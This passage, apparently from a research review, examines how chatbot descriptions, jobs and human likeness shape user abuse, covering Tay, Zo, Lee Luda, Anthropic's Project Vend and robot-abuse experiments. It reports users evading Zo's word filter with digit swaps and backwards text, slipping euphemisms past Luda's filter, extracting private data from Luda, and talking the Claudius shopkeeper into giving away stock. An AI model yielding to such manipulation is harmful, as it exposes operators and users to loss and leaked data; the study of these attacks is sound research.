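Microsoft had launched Xiaoice in China in 2014. By 2016 about 40 million people were using it, according to a Microsoft blog post quoted in Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots*. Neff and Nagy put the number of registered users at 20 million. Many young people turned to it after a heartbreak or the loss of a job, and often told it "I love you". One of Xiaoice's own messages captures its appeal: "It's not what you talk about that's important, but who you talk with." Some people also used it for practical purposes, such as convincing their parents they were in a relationship.

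Tay and Xiaoice differed less in conversation than in their descriptions. Neff and Nagy describe Xiaoice as opinionated and often capricious, and it sometimes resisted the person it was talking to. The developers had deliberately made both bots unpredictable. Users may find this behavior charming if they expect a good listener, but take it as a challenge if they expect a bot with no restraint. The description would then be shaping their reaction, but nobody tested this on Xiaoice's users.

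It is also unclear how much technology Tay and Xiaoice shared. Neff and Nagy agree with Khadpe and colleagues that Microsoft based Tay on Xiaoice. Brinkman and Grudin, who worked with Microsoft's records, list four "siblings" built on the same technology: Xiaoice, Rinna in Japan and Indonesia, Ruuh in India, and Zo. But they discuss Tay separately. Even if the core of Tay came from Xiaoice, features such as "repeat after me" could make one chatbot much easier to attack than the other.

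### Five descriptions in hindsight

After their experiments, Khadpe and colleagues tried to explain how the public had received five real chatbots. They collected a published description of each and asked 50 people to rate its warmth and competence.

| Chatbot | Description | Ratings of the description | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaoice | "Sympathetic ear"; "empathetic social chatbot" | Warm | Millions of users |
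| Replika, a companion | "The AI companion who cares" | Warm, about as competent as Tay | Positive user behaviour |
| Woebot, for mental health | "Tiny conversations to feel your best" | Warm, about as competent as Tay | Positive user behaviour |
| Mitsuku, for general chat | "The world's best conversational chatbot" | Warm and exceptionally competent | Up to 30% of messages antisocial |
| Tay | "AI fam from the internet that's got zero chill" | Very low warmth | Withdrawn within 16 hours |

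The pattern resembles the experimental results. People treated warm chatbots well, except for the one with the most boastful description. Khadpe and colleagues say it is impossible to prove that the descriptions caused these outcomes, and caution against concluding that "metaphors alone are responsible".

There are good reasons for that caution. Khadpe and colleagues already knew what had happened to the five famous chatbots they chose. They could explain Tay's failure by its low warmth and Mitsuku's by its high competence, and with two explanations available for five cases, a good fit is unsurprising. The raters may also have recognised Tay's slogan from the news and rated it as cold because they knew what had happened to Tay. The phrase "empathetic social chatbot" comes from a technical paper about Xiaoice, so many of Xiaoice's Chinese users had probably never seen it.

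The outcomes aren't comparable either. The 30% for Mitsuku is a share of messages, and Khadpe and colleagues give no such figure for the other four chatbots. A high figure also isn't unusual for a general chatbot. Brinkman and Grudin cite a 2015 study that found profanity in 80% of conversations with the chatbot Cleverbot, compared with 15% of conversations between people. Stanford HAI's *How to Build a Likable Chatbot* (2021), a summary by one of the researchers, goes further and describes Mitsuku as "abandoned". But Mitsuku attracted a lot of users as well as a lot of abuse. Its developer had reported a quarter of a million interactions a day, and it won the Loebner Prize, a contest for the most humanlike chatbot, the last four times it was held.

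Replika's good reputation may also be partly due to its loose rules. Brinkman and Grudin note that it had few guardrails in its early years, and that people used it for sexual role-play. Its users therefore had less need for jailbreaks, so they could look better behaved than users of a stricter chatbot.

### Other explanations for Tay

Tay's design is the best-supported explanation for how badly it failed. The repeat function would have worked just as well if Microsoft had introduced Tay as a sympathetic listener. The game developer Zoë Quinn, a frequent target of online abuse, argued at the time that Microsoft should have expected a bot that learned from Twitter to learn abusive language, and should have asked how people could use it to hurt someone. But the design flaw better explains why the attack succeeded than why so many people wanted to attack, since most of 4chan's users could not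 have known about the repeat function when the first post appeared.

Twitter probably contributed to both. Tay's replies were public, so a troll could get it to post an offensive tweet that other people would see immediately. Xiaoice's users often confided in it about personal matters, and private conversations have no such audience. The contrast is imperfect, because Xiaoice was also available on Weibo, a public social network in China.

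The difference between the countries is harder to dismiss. Santa Clara University quotes the journalist Peter Bright, who said that China's censors delete forbidden messages and that users hold back because they might lose their accounts. He argued that nobody could have taught Xiaoice about the Tiananmen Square massacre because censors would have deleted the messages. Chinese users might therefore have treated Tay better too, however Microsoft described it. Bright called this explanation intuitive and did not test it. It also applies better to political provocation than to private insults, which can be cruel without containing anything a censor would look for.

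Xiaoice and Tay thus differed in much more than their descriptions. Comparing Microsoft's other related chatbots could help a little, since the company released them in several countries with different personalities, but Brinkman and Grudin's study of motives covers only Zo. A much better test would be to vary how a chatbot is described on a live platform and count the attacks under each description.

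### Zo as a test

Zo is a fairer comparison with Tay, because Microsoft released both in the same year as English-language chatbots with the persona of a young woman. Zo's description was much friendlier: "Always down to chat. Will make you LOL." Khadpe and colleagues suggest that Microsoft may have learned from Tay's reception.

The new description did not keep the trolls away. They made up 16% of the interested users in Brinkman and Grudin's sample, and 4chan and 8chan users still organised their six-day attack. This is evidence that a warm description isn't enough to protect a chatbot from people who want to embarrass its maker, but the description may still have had some effect. Zo inherited Tay's notoriety, and a second bot with "zero chill" might have attracted even more trolls. The description may also have worked on people who had never heard of Tay, and the organised attack isn't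 evidence about them either way.

Zo was not consistently warm in practice, either. Microsoft had designed it to avoid politics, religion and other contentious subjects. IEEE Spectrum reports that if someone kept pressing, Zo could leave with a line such as "im better than u bye", which didn't fit its presentation as a bot that is always down to chat. Contrast theory would predict more irritation when a chatbot breaks a friendly promise than when a blunt one is rude. Zo's logs loosely fit this prediction. The users who raged at it usually became angrier when it stopped replying, though any chatbot that ignored them might have had the same effect.

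The attacks on Tay and Zo clearly had different outcomes. Tay lasted less than a day, but Zo stayed online. The trolls sent Zo almost 200,000 messages in six days, or about 200 each, and paused at one point to plan their next move. Zo's engineers had built a filter with more than 100,000 trigger words and phrases, and added tools that used context to detect whether a word such as "shoot" was harmless. The trolls replaced letters with digits and tried other disguises, including writing backwards, until they found that Zo checked for that too. Members of Microsoft's team had joined the trolls' forums, where they could read about new methods and prepare countermeasures. During the attack, the team blocked offensive terms as they appeared.

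These defences could stop an attack regardless of what the attackers thought of Zo, which a description cannot do. They were also extremely expensive, and Brinkman and Grudin report that working on them affected employees' mental health.

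## How a system's stated job changes what users try

Tay and Zo had much the same job, to chat and entertain, so comparing them doesn't show what happens when the job changes. If a maker gave the same cheerful character the job of keeping people company, selling them shoes or guarding a password, users would probably try different things in each case.

A system's stated job affects who uses it, because people choose systems by what they are for. A companion app attracts people who are lonely or want a romance, while a shop assistant mostly meets shoppers. The job also suggests to users what is fair. Haggling is normal in some kinds of shopping, and in a game where a bot guards a password, the goal is to get the password. Most people would condemn using the same trick on a bot that protects medical records. Finally, the job determines what an attacker can gain, such as discounts from a shop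 assistant or sexual role-play from a companion.

A machine's job can also change how much people think it feels. Wang and Krumhuber's social robots seemed more emotional than their economic ones. Pauketat and colleagues cite that work as evidence that people show more concern for an AI's welfare and rights if it seems to help others. Many users of the Korean companion Lee Luda treated it harshly, although users would be gentlest with companions if their behaviour followed these attitudes.

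### Lee Luda

The startup Scatter Lab launched the chatbot Lee Luda (also spelled Iruda) on Facebook Messenger in December 2020. Its persona was a 20-year-old female student, and its job was to chat like a friend. Within weeks it had around 400,000 users, according to DW's *'Deepfakes' rattle South Korea's tech culture* (2021), or more than 750,000, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*.

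Some male users quickly turned conversations with Luda to sex, and people then shared suggestions online for making it a "sex slave". The reporter Choi Eun-young wrote in *'Female College Student AI' Iruda Faces Homophobia Controversy* that Scatter Lab had blocked sexual keywords, but some users tried to get round the filter with euphemisms. Others got Luda to make discriminatory remarks, and it called lesbians "disgusting". On 11 January 2021, 19 days after launch, Scatter Lab announced that it was suspending the service.

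Three days earlier, the company's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, had said that socially unacceptable behaviour towards an AI was "fully expected". He also said that Luda did not learn immediately from its users, unlike Tay, which he believed had. If he was right about Luda, people who taught it to be submissive probably affected only their own conversations, and its hateful remarks came from something other than trolls teaching it to make them.

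The entrepreneur Lee Jae-woong blamed Luda's persona, saying that women of her age easily become targets of sexual harassment in Korea and that the developers would have chosen differently if they had kept this in mind (The Korea Times, 2021). He may well be right, but Luda's job probably mattered too. A student character who sold cinema tickets could answer a sexual remark by returning to the sale, while a companion has no such task to return to because its whole job is conversation.

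Luda's job also affected what users could get from it. To make it sound like a real friend, Scatter Lab had trained it on about 9.4 billion private messages from 600,000 users of its other apps. Luda chose its replies from a database of 100 million messages written by women in their twenties. South Korea's privacy regulator found that the company had made no effort to delete or encrypt names, phone numbers and addresses in the training messages. Some users who asked Luda an everyday question, such as where to have chicken delivered, received what looked like private information. Some were astonished, but others had been trying to get it. A ticket-selling system that worked from a list of films would have had no private information of this kind to reveal.

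The regulator fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won (about $93,000) in April 2021. According to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, a Seoul court ordered the company in June 2025 to pay affected users up to 400,000 won each, and the ruling is under appeal.

### What Luda's users posted

Luda's fans posted screenshots of their chats in their forum on DC Inside, a Korean site similar to Reddit. For *Evaluating How Users Game and Display Conversation with Human-Like Agents*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2022) collected 639 of these dialogues from the first eight days of January 2021. Three researchers used the screenshot and the post's title to label what each user was testing, if anything. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2025) turned the collection into *RICoTA*, a dataset for evaluating language models. They dropped 30 dialogues on which the researchers had failed to agree, leaving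 609.

| What the user was testing | Dialogues | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 300 | 49% |
| Technical ability, such as memory or handling of typos | 109 | 18% |
| Views on social issues | 70 | 11% |
| Dating or "taming" | 59 | 10% |
| Reactions to hate speech or sexual harassment | 51 | 8% |
| Private information | 20 | 3% |

"Taming" means making the bot submissive or steering it towards whatever the user finds satisfying, which is often sexual. Taming depends much more on the bot's job as a companion than technical tests do, since people try out the memory of any new chatbot, for example. It is also close to what a companion is for. Scatter Lab wanted people to grow fond of Luda, so a user who flirts with it may be using it as intended or playing a game with it. Cho and colleagues counted romantic chats as taming only if the user seemed to want a particular kind of gratification. The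 researchers agreed moderately on this label, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The topic of a chat doesn't show what the user was trying to do. In 251 of the 609 dialogues, users talked to Luda as a friend or romantic partner, and 84 contained sexual perversion or harassment. Some romantic chats were not dating games. In others, Luda raised an offensive subject with users who weren't trying to test it, and they posted the exchange in surprise.

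The shares describe forum posts, which are good evidence of what people tried with Luda but a poor guide to how often users as a whole tried it. Even by the lower estimate, Luda had more than 650 users for every dialogue in the dataset, and one enthusiast could have posted many times. As with the Reddit screenshots of companion chatbots, dull conversations are probably missing, so the true share of dialogues without any test may be higher than 49%. But fans may treat a character better than other people do, which would make the true share lower. Cho and colleagues ended their sample when trolls began to flood the forum, so it leaves out what may have been the most hostile period.

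Choi and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to identify each user's purpose. It chose the same label as the researchers in only 38% of cases, while answering "no test" every time would have matched 49%. Its most conspicuous error was to see tests in ordinary chats. It labelled one chat as an attempt to extract personal information because the user had asked about Luda's university and height. Whether such questions are suspicious depends partly on the system's job. Friends often ask each other these things, but a customer who asked a bank's chatbot how tall it was would obviously be playing with it.

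None of this shows that the companion job caused the taming or the harassment. That would require similar data on the same character in a different job. Choi and colleagues point out that the conversations with Luda differ greatly from those in MultiWOZ, a dataset of dialogues about practical tasks. But people produced those dialogues for researchers, with a human playing the machine, so the dataset doesn't show how the public would treat a real booking bot. A practical job doesn't guarantee good treatment. Chaves and Gerosa use the term "damage control" for a chatbot's responses to harassment, testing and questions it can't answer, and their survey found research on this for both task-managing bots and general chatbots.

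### A bot that corrects people

A companion at least offers people something they want. People might respond much worse to a bot whose job is to talk to them about their bad behaviour, especially if they have just behaved badly. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) worked with the moderators of seven large Reddit communities to test such a bot between August 2023 and April 2024. They invited people to talk to it after moderators had removed one of their comments and a classifier had rated the comment as toxic. They did not pay participants.

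About 12% of those invited accepted, and the chatbots held 553 conversations, with a median of three messages from each side. Among the conversations in which the person replied, 21% contained trolling or hostility, such as swearing at the bot, dismissing it or trying to jailbreak it, and 21% contained some self-reflection. The self-reflection did not always involve remorse. One person only admitted to enjoying angry outbursts "from the safety of a keyboard", but others thanked the bot or asked it how to behave better.

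Some participants objected to the bot's job. One asked, "The actual purpose of this bot is to piss me off, right?" Another thought it was there to enforce "namby-pamby speech patterns". Many found the bot condescending, and those who felt judged often left or became hostile. Would-be trolls usually gave up quickly. Foote and colleagues suggest the trolls were bored because the bot never lost its temper.

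Because of these complaints, the researchers changed the bot's job halfway through. In the first wave, they invited people to discuss the removed comment, and the bot opened by asking why the person had written it. In the second, they invited people to talk more generally about how they interacted on Reddit. The bot was more casual and opened with a question about either what makes an online conversation productive or something the person was not proud of.

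| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| People who accepted the invitation | 20% | 9% |
| Conversations with hostility | 29% | 11% |
| Conversations with self-reflection | 12% | 34% |

The gentler job came with far less hostility, but this could be because different people accepted. If everyone who accepted had chatted with the bot, 1,000 invitations would have led to about 58 hostile conversations in the first wave and 10 in the second. Acceptances fell by more than 100 per 1,000 invitations, so the whole drop in hostility could have come from angry people ignoring the second invitation. The rise in self-reflection is harder to explain this way, because the same calculation gives about 24 reflective conversations in the first wave and 31 in the second, even though fewer than half as many people accepted. The new approach probably did encourage reflection, though the researchers also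 switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 during the study.

The bot receives less abuse whether a gentler job calms hostile people or keeps them away. Which of these happens may not matter much to an operator, but it matters to anyone who wants to reach the hostile people. Those with the most toxic comment histories were the most likely to be hostile to the bot. Within each wave, the study detected no difference between people who had been assigned to a bot and people who hadn't in how many toxic comments they posted over the following month.

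### An AI shopkeeper

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a trial in which a version of Claude called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a fridge with some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Anthropic and its partner, the AI evaluation company Andon Labs, gave it the job of making a profit and very little character beyond a name. Claudius contrasts with Luda, which had an elaborate character and no practical task.

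Claudius's customers, who were Anthropic employees, "immediately tried to get it to misbehave". Some asked how to make harmful substances, which people might try with any chatbot, and Claudius refused. Most of the other attempts were specific to a shop. Customers talked Claudius into handing out discount codes, lowering prices it had already quoted, and giving away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. Anthropic's account mentions no taming or sexual harassment. This may be because Claudius lacked a persona, or because few employees would sexually harass a bot in front of their colleagues.

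The same group of customers that exploited the shopkeeper, Claudius, also helped protect it, sometimes in the same chat channel. One pointed out that it was charging $3 for a drink that was free in the staff fridge next to it. Another asked why it gave Anthropic employees a discount when they were nearly all of its customers. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a later phase in which Claudius was about to agree to a contract for onions at a fixed future price when an employee warned that US law had banned such deals since 1958.

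For the later phase, Anthropic gave Claudius newer models, better tools and a second AI as its boss. Discounts fell by about 80%. Customers had also begun to tire of asking for them, largely because they had moved on to other tricks, such as trying to buy gold bars below the market price. When the testing slowed down after many months, Anthropic suspected that the novelty was wearing off, so it passed the shop to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* and let them attack it.

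In an article that To Vima carried, the *Journal*'s Joanna Stern wrote that Claudius kept to its rules while only a few people were talking to it. Then the *Journal* let nearly 70 journalists into the chat, and they "collectively tried to outsmart" it. Within days Claudius had given away almost all its stock, including a PlayStation 5, and was more than $1,000 in debt. A newer version with an AI boss resisted for a while, then also made everything free.

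The journalists can't have been mainly after the goods. The loss came to about $15 for each journalist, yet one of them exchanged more than 140 messages with Claudius to win it over. The machine also had no locks or sensors, so a reporter could have just taken a snack. Stern had fitted a security camera, which may have deterred some people, but the journalists seem to have thought it was fair to trick Claudius and wrong to steal from it. People elsewhere may not have made that distinction, as one Anthropic employee claimed to have seen people taking items without paying.

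These results don't show that people generally exploit AI shopkeepers. Anthropic says its employees are not entirely typical customers, and it wanted the journalists to find weaknesses. The experiment's organisers bore the losses, not a human shopkeeper. No one ran the same shop with a human answering the chat, so it isn't clear how much of the pressure for discounts was due to the seller being an AI.

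A shop open to the public would give better evidence. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes Andon Market, a boutique where an AI agent called Luna handles hiring, stock and pricing. Its customers include people with no connection to an AI company. But Axios calls it "part store and part social experiment", so some visitors may come to see what the AI will do. Human attendants also greet customers and restock the shelves, and people may behave better in front of them.

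### Invitations to attack

The newspaper trial was close to being a contest. Claudius's official job was to sell snacks, but its customers knew that its makers wanted to see whether they could break it. A game in which a bot guards a secret is openly a contest, because resisting attack is the bot's stated job. Players have permission to attack and may win a prize or bragging rights. Their attacks aren't a sign of hostility, and a high number of attempts may only mean that the game is popular. The results can show how well the bot's defences work, but they are a poor guide to how many people would attack the same bot if it had an ordinary job, such as selling shoes.

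Some makers may accidentally invite attacks by claiming that an ordinary product is hard to break. The trial at the *Journal* is consistent with this. Anthropic had offered the newspaper a "supposedly smarter", stricter version of its shopkeeper, and when it arrived, the reporter who had sent the 140 messages came back and defeated it too. However, she had permission to attack both versions, and the new one had started charging for snacks again, which gave her another reason to return.

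The studies of Luda and of the Reddit bots can't settle the question either, because neither compared a product whose maker called it secure with one whose maker didn't. A fair test would release the same bot to similar audiences with and without the claim, and count everyone who tried to break it. Counting only successful attacks would be misleading, because if the bot was hard to break, the claim might double the number of attackers without increasing the number of successful attacks.

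## Whether seeming human restrains abuse

Makers of AI systems have to decide how human a system should seem, whatever its purpose. A chatbot can have a first name, moods and a sense of humour, or it can answer like a search engine. There are good reasons to expect people to treat the more human version either better or worse.

Most people want to think of themselves as decent, which is hard to do while hurting something that can suffer. Aggressors often get round this by seeing their victims as slightly less able to think and feel, which psychologists call *dehumanisation*. If people do the same with machines, they should find it harder to insult a chatbot that seems to have a mind.

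Perceiving a mind in a robot might protect it from abuse, but it also makes the robot a possible victim. Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel point out in *Pay Them No Mind* (2021) that bullying makes sense only if the bully thinks the victim can be intimidated or humiliated. Human likeness can also raise expectations. Someone who would shrug at an error message may feel let down when a chatbot called Emma makes pleasant conversation but then misunderstands the same question three times.

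"Seeming human" also covers several things, including a system's looks, abilities, way of talking and what its maker says about its feelings. These may have different effects. In *I saw it on YouTube*, Kuster studied how 160 people responded to online videos of Boston Dynamics robots and a Roomba vacuum cleaner. Unexpectedly humanlike abilities seemed to be a stronger sign of a mind than appearance, but appearance may have attracted more compassion.

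### Electric shocks and a hammer

*Exploring the abuse of robots* (Bartneck and Hu, 2008) adapted Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. Milgram told participants to give a "learner" increasingly strong electric shocks for making mistakes. The learner was an actor who received no shocks but pretended to be in pain. In the version that Bartneck and Hu copied, 40% of participants continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

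Bartneck and Hu repeated Milgram's obedience experiment with a robot in place of the actor. Twenty students and employees at a Dutch university taught the robot pairs of words and gave it electric shocks, raising the voltage by 15 volts each time. The robot shook its arms, begged them to stop and said that the shocks were hurting it. If a participant wanted to stop, the experimenter urged them to go on. All 20 reached 450 volts, whereas Milgram's participants had stopped at 315 volts on average.

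The participants showed compassion for the robot, but its pleas protected it much less than the human learner's pleas had protected him. The robot's pleas may still have had some effect. Bartneck and Hu did not test a silent robot, and because every participant reached the maximum shock, the experiment could not have shown that some robots get more mercy than others. In a similar experiment they cite, everyone who could not see a virtual character gave it the maximum shock, compared with 17 of the 23 people who could see it, so people may show more restraint toward a character they can see.

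In their second experiment, Bartneck and Hu gave each of 25 design students a small crawling robot that moved towards light. Some students got a "smart" robot that followed a torch easily. Others got a "stupid" one that kept veering off because the researchers had turned down one of its two light sensors. After three minutes, a computer always reported that the robot had not evolved enough intelligence. The experimenter then handed the student a hammer and said they must kill the robot to stop it passing on its genes.

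Students gave the stupid robot about three times as many blows as the intelligent one. Bartneck and Hu's test statistic implies that the robot's intelligence accounted for about 18% of the variation in blows, after allowing for the student's gender. That is a large effect, but chance alone would produce one at least this large about 4.5% of the time.

The number of blows is also a poor measure of cruelty. The students had to keep hitting the robot until it stopped moving and its lights went out, so a student who hit it once, hard, may have been trying to spare it, while one who tapped it many times may have been reluctant to hurt it. The damage to the smart and stupid robots did not differ significantly. Bartneck and Hu had hoped to measure how long the students hesitated, but a camera fault lost the sound for two-thirds of them.

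Neither robot seemed especially human. They differed in how well they followed a torch, which is closer to competence than to feeling, and students may have thought that the smart one cost more. Several students said they felt bad about what they had done, and one called it "inhumane", but they did it because an experimenter insisted. Someone insulting a chatbot at home is under no such pressure, so we can't learn much from either experiment about how often people would choose to abuse a machine.

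### Insults and the minds people see

Keijsers and Bartneck (2018), in *Mindless Robots get Bullied*, studied insults instead. They had people talk online to a virtual robot, which was more humanlike for some participants than for others, and measured how aggressively the participants replied. They also primed some participants to feel powerful, because people who feel powerful tend to see less mind in others.

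The less mind people attributed to the robot, the more aggressively they replied, but the robot's human likeness did not itself predict aggression. A designer has only partial control over how much mind people attribute to a robot.

Unexpectedly, priming people to feel powerful did not make them see less mind in the robot, and it significantly reduced their abuse of the less humanlike one. One explanation is that robots make some people feel threatened, and feeling powerful reassures them.

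The link between seeing a mind in a robot and not abusing it is only a correlation. People may insult a robot because they think it has no mind, or they may decide it has no mind after insulting it. Hearing about harm can have the opposite effect. According to PsyPost's *People attribute minds to robots and corpses that are targets of harm*, participants attributed more mind to a social robot called George after reading that a scientist had stabbed it with a scalpel.

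A follow-up experiment tested the idea about threat. Participants taught a small humanoid robot called Nao to recognise emotions in faces, and after each wrong answer they could restrict its energy supply. The less energy it had, the dimmer its lights and the more slurred its speech. The researchers treated a lower energy setting as a harsher punishment. Online, 143 people taught an animated Nao, and 74 taught a real one in a laboratory.

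Before the task, everyone watched a short video about robots. For some, it ended with a 20-second warning that robots could replace human workers and that prominent figures feared the unrestricted development of AI. People who saw more mind in the robot punished it less if they had not heard the warning, but more if they had.

This may explain why seeing a mind in a machine doesn't consistently protect it. People may pity a robot that seems to have a mind if they think of it as a pupil, but resent it if they think of it as a rival. A maker that advertises its AI as a replacement for human staff and also gives it a lively personality may therefore provoke resentment. But the researchers measured mind perception after the punishments, so it is unclear whether participants saw a mind in the robot before they punished it or only afterward. Lowering a robot's energy when an experimenter has asked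 for feedback is also much milder than abuse.

People were generally gentler with the real robot than with the animated one. That could be because the real one had a body, but the participants also differed. Those online were crowdworkers with an average age of 40, while those in the laboratory were mostly in their twenties and had signed up through a university.

### Telling people that a robot has feelings

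Makers control how they describe a robot to users, though not what users believe about it. Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel tested the effect of such descriptions by introducing the same robot in two ways. One introduction said that the robot had "his very own personality" and had been "very excited and a little nervous" about its first experiment. The other said that it was programmed to appear social and, being a robot, had felt neither excited nor nervous.

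In a pilot study with 51 people, longer versions of these texts changed how much people believed the robot could think and feel. Ratings averaged 2.64 on a five-point scale after the "mind" version and 1.90 after the other, so many who read about the robot's feelings evidently still doubted them.

In the first main experiment, 193 people read one of the introductions and then a story in which someone mistreated the robot, for example by insulting it or by switching it off after it had asked to stay on. People condemned the mistreatment slightly more when they had read that the robot had a mind (an average of 3.27 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.96). The introduction explained only about 2.4% of the variation in their answers.

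Keijsers and colleagues also varied whether the robot in the story said nothing, objected in neutral terms or objected emotionally. The robot's reaction made a small difference overall, but no two reactions differed reliably from each other. If objecting helps a robot at all, it may matter less whether the robot does so emotionally than whether it objects.

In the second experiment, 67 people spent ten minutes with Vector, a real robot small enough to hold in one hand. They worked through a list of kind and unkind things to try, which included stroking its back, asking it for a fist bump, calling it a bad robot and shaking it upside down. Again, those who had read that Vector had a mind condemned mistreatment more, scoring 3.98 on a five-point scale compared with 3.57 for the other participants. The difference is about half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect.

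To give participants a chance to humiliate Vector, the researchers also asked them to choose one of four reviews to display beside the robot at the laboratory's open day. All four were positive and about equally informative, but two were condescending. The introduction did not significantly affect whether people chose a condescending review. Surprisingly, people who condemned mistreatment more strongly were more likely to choose one, with each additional point on the condemnation scale roughly tripling the odds.

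The experiment was too small to show that telling people about a robot's feelings has no effect on their behaviour. With 67 participants, it would usually have missed any difference smaller than about a third of one group choosing a condescending review compared with two-thirds of the other. Choosing such a review also may not be hostile. People often talk down to pets they adore, and participants who had grown fond of Vector might have liked a patronising review of it out of similar affection.

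The experiment is still a good reason not to treat moral opinions as a measure of behaviour. Bartneck and Keijsers (2020) provide another in *The morality of abusing a robot*. They showed people 16 video clips of violence and abuse against either a human or a robot, and viewers did not judge abuse of the robot significantly more acceptable than abuse of the human. If people acted on such judgments, Bartneck and Hu's participants would have been about as reluctant to shock a robot as Milgram's were to shock a person.

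When the victims in the clips fought back, viewers judged the robots more harshly than the humans, mainly because they saw the robots' response as more abusive. A chatbot designed to answer insults with insults may therefore lose the sympathy of people who read the exchange.

### When humanlike chatbots make mistakes

Real conversations provide some evidence that human likeness attracts abuse. In 283 conversations with the chatbot Cleverbot, users were more verbally aggressive and made more sexual comments when its behaviour seemed more human. But nobody had assigned these users to a more or less humanlike Cleverbot, so the abuse may have come first and made the chatbot seem more human. For example, a chatbot seems more human if it responds to an insult with a sharp retort than if it changes the subject.

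Some of the sexual or romantic comments may also have been tests. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), 11 of 22 people deliberately tested a humanlike chatbot called Day. One told it "I love you" to find out whether it had the same traits as a human.

Experiments can separate the effect of human likeness from what users bring to a conversation. In *The Paradoxical Role of Humanness in Aggression Toward Conversational Agents* (2023), Brendel, Hildebrandt and colleagues gave 175 people either a humanlike chatbot or a plainer one. Both worked without errors, and the researchers saw no increase in frustration or aggression with the humanlike one, so human likeness alone was evidently not enough to provoke people.

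They then repeated the experiment with 201 new people and made both chatbots commit a series of errors. This time, frustration with the errors led to aggression, especially among impulsive people. Perceived human likeness affected this in three ways:

- It directly increased frustration when the chatbot made errors, as one would expect if people hold a humanlike chatbot to a higher standard.
- It made people more satisfied with the service, which reduced their frustration.
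- It made frustrated people less likely to use highly offensive words.

The first two effects work against each other, so making a chatbot more humanlike could increase or decrease the number of insults. The net effect presumably depends on how often the chatbot fails and how pleasant it is otherwise. The third effect is on the severity of the insults, which can change independently of their number.

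Suppose 1,000 people use a faulty, plain chatbot, and 100 of them swear at it, 40 in highly offensive terms. Another 1,000 use a humanlike version with the same faults, and 120 swear at it, but only 20 in highly offensive terms. An operator would conclude that the human persona had failed if it counted everyone who swore, but that it had worked if it counted only those who used highly offensive terms.

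This explanation resolves part of the conflict between the studies. More humanlike behaviour can go with more aggression, as it did with Cleverbot, even if a human persona also makes people hold back their worst insults. It doesn't explain the sexual comments, because people seldom proposition a chatbot out of frustration with its errors. The gender a maker gives its chatbot may affect those comments more than how human the chatbot seems.

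The first two effects are less certain than the overall link between errors and aggression. Brendel and colleagues controlled which chatbot people used and whether it failed, but not how satisfied they were. Some people may have rated the service low because they were already frustrated, in which case satisfaction did not reduce their frustration.

Frustration could explain why Zeng's team found that hostility rose after apologies, since apologies often follow mistakes. If an operator's users are mostly ordinary customers, fixing the system's errors will probably prevent more abuse than changing its persona, and it has no obvious drawback.

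### Describing an AI as sentient or autonomous

A maker may suggest that its AI can feel (sentience) or act by itself (autonomy). Pauketat's team concluded that sentience raises moral consideration more than autonomy does, while autonomy raises perceived threat more, but in their separate results this contrast is small and depends on how they made the comparison.

All four experiments used descriptions of Corion, a fictional "smart artificial assistant". In the autonomous version, a cool breeze blew into the room and Corion turned itself on, then decided to read about wind instead of doing calculations. In the sentient version, the same breeze gave Corion intense pleasure. Participants then answered questions about Corion's mind and about robots and AIs in general.

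The first experiment, with 254 people, compared an autonomous Corion with a non-autonomous one. The second, with 256 people, compared a sentient Corion with a non-sentient one. The table gives the approximate change each description produced on a scale from 1 to 7.

| View of robots and AIs in general | Autonomous description | Sentient description |
|---|---|---|
| People should treat them well | +0.6 | +0.3 (not significant) |
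| Fairness applies to them | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| They may harm people | +0.5 | +0.5 |

These figures don't match the overall conclusion. Autonomy raised moral consideration at least as much as sentience did, and the two raised perceived threat about equally. The contrast between the two qualities appears only in the third and fourth experiments, with 741 and 1,451 people, in which every participant read about both qualities and was told whether Corion had each one.

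In the third experiment, sentience explained about 4% of the variation in how well people thought AIs should be treated, compared with 1% for autonomy. In the fourth and largest, each explained about 2%. Only autonomy increased perceived threat in these two experiments, and it explained at most 1% of the variation in it.

Pauketat and colleagues suggest that sentience seemed threatening in the second experiment, but not later, because people who read that Corion could feel also assumed that it could act for itself. Their ratings of its autonomy rose by about 37 points out of 100. When the later descriptions said directly whether Corion was autonomous, sentience no longer made AI seem more threatening. News about AI had also changed by the third experiment, which took place after the release of ChatGPT.

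If this explanation is right, a maker that presents its companion as having feelings may unintentionally make it seem independent and therefore slightly threatening. The maker could avoid this by saying clearly that the companion acts only when the user asks.

The descriptions changed people's beliefs about Corion far more than their views of what AIs deserve. In the second experiment, the sentient description raised Corion's sentience rating from 6 to 69 out of 100, but moral consideration rose by less than half a point on a seven-point scale. In the fourth experiment, an AI with neither quality received the least consideration, but an AI with both received no more than an AI with one. More elaborate claims about an AI's inner life may therefore gain it little extra sympathy.

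### What short descriptions cannot show

Short written scenarios like these, which researchers call *vignettes*, leave out most of what leads to abuse. Nobody who read about Corion had to put up with its mistakes or had a chance to insult it.

The questions about treatment and harm were also about AIs in general. Someone can agree that AIs deserve respect and still swear at one that has just deleted a file. Before answering, every participant read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues went home. Because everyone read this story, it can't explain why answers differed between the descriptions, but it may have made people more sympathetic to Corion than they would be to a chatbot with no such story.

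Behaviour is especially hard to predict from perceived threat. People who find an AI threatening might attack it, avoid it or treat it with caution. The experiment with the Nao robot suggests that feeling threatened can make people harsher towards a machine they believe has a mind, but Pauketat and colleagues did not give participants an opportunity to act harshly.

It is also unclear how long a description matters once people start using the system. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, recruited 46 people at places such as fairs, shopping venues and a museum. Half read that an AI companion called Jackie had a "deep mind and emotion", and the other half that it had no mind or emotion behind its social functions. Everyone then chatted with the same companion for 15 minutes.

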